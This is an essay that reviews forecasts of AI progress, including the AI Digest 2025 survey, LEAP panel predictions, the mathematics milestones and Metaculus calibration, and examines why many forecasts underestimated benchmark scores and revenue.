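Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI trends, collected forecasts from 421 people of how AI would develop that year. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Respondents could add 80% intervals to their forecasts, so the survey is an unusually direct test of AI forecast ranges. Epoch AI compared the forecasts with what happened.

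| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
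| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Overall, 77% of the intervals contained the result, as did 81% of those for the five benchmarks, and both figures are close to 80%. However, all the intervals on a question are checked against the same result, so the table contains seven tests rather than hundreds. Fewer than four in ten respondents gave intervals. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the 86% may refer to the lower score.

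Forecasters underestimated progress on some benchmarks and overestimated it on others. On the logit scale, they expected about half of the actual gain on Cybench and three quarters of the gain on OSWorld, but about twice the gain on SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents did not extrapolate the Cybench trend, and many thought companies would avoid reporting scores that suggested dangerous abilities.

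Forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, in large part because the survey's starting figure was out of date. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion if applied to the December figure. That would have closed about half the gap between forecast and outcome on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold, while many respondents had assumed two- to threefold.

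The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave this a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters. For the last category, many respondents doubted that models would invent new kinds of threat. They were probably right, but the rating could also rise if models gave useful help to people with basic training, and it rose for that reason.

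### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

AI has already passed or nearly reached the forecasts for several questions from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), ahead of the questions' deadlines. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed these forecasts in October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | About 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
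| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro programming problems in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

GPT-5.2 has already scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, which was the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But a reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, whereas the best models had each solved one when the survey began. With so few problems, a 95% interval for GPT-5.2's underlying success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for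 the end of 2025.

Exactly when models passed the forecast time horizon of 3.4 hours hardly matters. Even if growth had slowed to the old seven-month doubling time on 8 May, the horizon would still reach about 6.7 hours by the end of the year, nearly twice the forecast.

A list like this exaggerates how often forecasters underestimated AI progress. Record scores can only rise, so a forecast can be proved too low long before its deadline, but it can't be proved too high until then. For example, Todd's median of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. The AI Digest survey and the tournament's three benchmark questions avoid this problem because their deadlines have passed, so their results deserve more weight.

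Todd's record also shows why it matters how much probability an interval is meant to cover. Three of the five results fell inside Todd's intervals, and two were far above them. LEAP usually asks for the 25th and 75th percentiles. If Todd's intervals ran between those points, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect to miss two or three out of five. The size of the FrontierMath error is more worrying than the number of misses, since 94% is far from 32%.

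### Mathematics

Some of the largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers' median estimate was that AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in 27 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. They expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 22 years. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for solving a famous open problem was about 2054. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

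If the chance per year stayed constant, a median of 2054 would still imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. Forecasters who answered more recently gave similar numbers. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, months before the solution, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year.

The experts in LEAP's second survey, in August and September 2025, disagreed widely about whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and a quarter put it at 30% or less (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The most optimistic quarter now looks much closer to the truth. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few public figures to predict such rapid progress, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI forecasts, called the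 prediction "pure fantasy".

Some of the low probabilities may still earn good scores. Dan Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027, for example, allowed for the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait. If the question resolves "no", the forecast will score well even though AI solved the problem. That score would reflect Mayland's careful reading of the rules rather than a correct prediction about the mathematics.

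### Correct forecasts and overestimates

Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026. This is easier to get right than a benchmark score, because national statistics usually change little over a year or two. Some forecasters may also have been right for the wrong reason, because they expected AI to progress slowly. It progressed faster than they expected but took longer to affect the economy, so they shouldn't be confident about the economy of 2030.

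Forecasts of technology have generally held up better than forecasts of politics. According to *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly described chatbots developing into agents and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024, but its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions mostly failed. The yearly predictions in an investor's publication show a similar difference. Graded on the State of AI Report's *Predictions* page, they scored 63% on 16 research predictions and 38% on four about geopolitics, though four is a very small sample.

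Some people did expect too much. By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included claims that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, so we can't use it to estimate how often ordinary forecasters expect too much. Todd's review found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

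Those lists also give no probabilities. The State of AI Report says that its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. It was wrong about the deadline, but companies later spent that much. A list of hits and misses counts this prediction as wrong, although a probability distribution over dates would have received some credit.

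### Why so many forecasts were too slow

Forecasting errors varied by method. Surveys of AI researchers greatly underestimated progress in mathematics, and superforecasters usually predicted slower AI progress than experts did. Extrapolations of time horizons from all data since 2019 also underestimated progress, while extrapolations from 2025 data alone came close. AI 2027 was one of the few detailed forecasts that predicted faster progress than occurred.

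Todd's main explanation is that people expected progress to return to its older, slower trend. In early 2025, there was little evidence that the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something between the two. The experts' answer of 3.4 hours to the panel's time-horizon question fits this explanation well, because it matches the old seven-month doubling time. Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of a 135-day doubling time would have given about 5.6 hours for the end of 2026. Todd forecast 6 hours. Hedging between the trends was reasonable in early 2025, but by April 2026 the faster one had lasted long enough to deserve more weight.

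Todd also admits to treating every point in a percentage score as equally hard to gain. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. How much this mistake matters for FrontierMath depends on the starting point. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 24% in December 2024, and the best score a year later was 40.7%. The table extends those results to September 2026.

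| Starting score in December 2024 | Straight line | Logit line | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 70% | 91% | 94% |
| 24%, after o3 | 53% | 55% | 94% |

The logit line was accurate only if the forecaster treated o3's jump as part of the trend, and the choice of scale made almost no difference if they treated it as a one-off. The first MATH forecast was far too low even on the logit scale, where the 2021 forecasters expected only about a quarter of the gain that occurred.

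A third explanation is that people doubted whether benchmark scores would carry over to real achievements. Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. That doubt was wrong in mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Problem in the same month that it reached 94% on FrontierMath. It was more reasonable elsewhere. AI has not yet had a large effect on employment, and OpenAI's agents still fail at many internal tasks that are much shorter than those METR's benchmark suggests they can complete. But customers have spent more on AI than even the bullish AI Digest respondents expected. Benchmark scores have predicted some kinds of real-world results well and others poorly, so forecasters need to ask about each kind separately.

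Habits from short-range forecasting could also lead forecasters to underestimate AI progress. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests that forecasters learn from short-range questions that things change more slowly than people think. This is consistent with the tournament results, where superforecasters expected less progress than experts in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate. But these habits can't explain why AI researchers, who don't spend their careers on short-range forecasts, were so wrong about mathematics.

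Some errors came from outdated information. In the tournament's first round, superforecasters put their 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 at 55%. A model called Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering, and many seem not to have known about it. Their forecasts were higher in a later round. In the AI Digest survey, FrontierMath forecasts made before o3 were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high. A forecast can go out of date within weeks, so planners should check which models a panel knew about when it answered.

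### How much independent evidence there is

Suppose a forecaster gives medians for ten AI measures, and eight or more results land above them. If the results were independent, this would happen to a well-calibrated forecaster only about 5% of the time. If all ten depended on whether AI progress speeds up, it could happen almost half the time. Many recent errors share a cause in this way, because the same few models set the records in mathematics, coding and time horizons and also brought in the revenue.

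The choice of questions may create another bias. People usually build benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, which gives developers a reason to improve their models on those tasks. A reader of Steinhardt's first review cited LAMBADA, a language test on which scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Scores on new benchmarks might therefore rise rapidly even when AI ability in general improves steadily. Forecasters could allow for this by checking how scores on earlier benchmarks rose in their first year.

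These results don't show whose AGI forecasts are most reliable. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). One reason is that people who expect the same scores next year can still disagree about what those scores mean.

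A few of the tournament's longer-range questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts' forecast, but a "no" would barely help to show which group forecast better, because both expected it.

### Whether AI is a special failure of forecasting

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well in other fields seem to fail for AI. He says top forecasters have underestimated its progress every year, but he also reports that some experts see no special problem.

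The sceptics have a reasonable case. Even good forecasters make many errors in the same direction when one unexpected change affects many questions, and the faster progress since 2024 could be such a change. Forecasting platforms are also well calibrated overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions in which events happened about as often as forecast across 12 fields, though the study found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

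An older review by Metaculus of its own AI questions supports the sceptics more directly. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the crowd had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Metaculus calculated that even a perfectly calibrated crowd giving those probabilities would do worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. On 88 questions about quantities or dates, the crowd scored 0.096, where spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range scored 0.172. (This score averages the Brier score over every possible threshold, so lower is better.)

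But Metaculus counted questions about laws, company strategy and the popularity of research topics as AI questions. A crowd could do well on those and still underestimate capabilities. Spreading probability evenly is also an easy rule to beat, and a trend line would have been harder. The review shows that AI forecasts contain useful information, but it can't rule out a bias towards predicting slow progress.

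The results from individual years count against the strongest version of both views. Forecasters underestimated progress in both 2022 and 2026, so a single run of bad luck is a less likely explanation. But Metaculus did well on MATH and MMLU in 2023, and the AI Digest intervals for 2025 contained the results about as often as they should have. Forecasters who had just seen a jump and used the newest data often did well. Correcting for the two mistakes about trends and percentages also improved Todd's forecasts. By contrast, the LEAP experts saw AI beat their benchmark forecasts in December 2025, but four months later their median forecast for the time horizon still followed the old trend.
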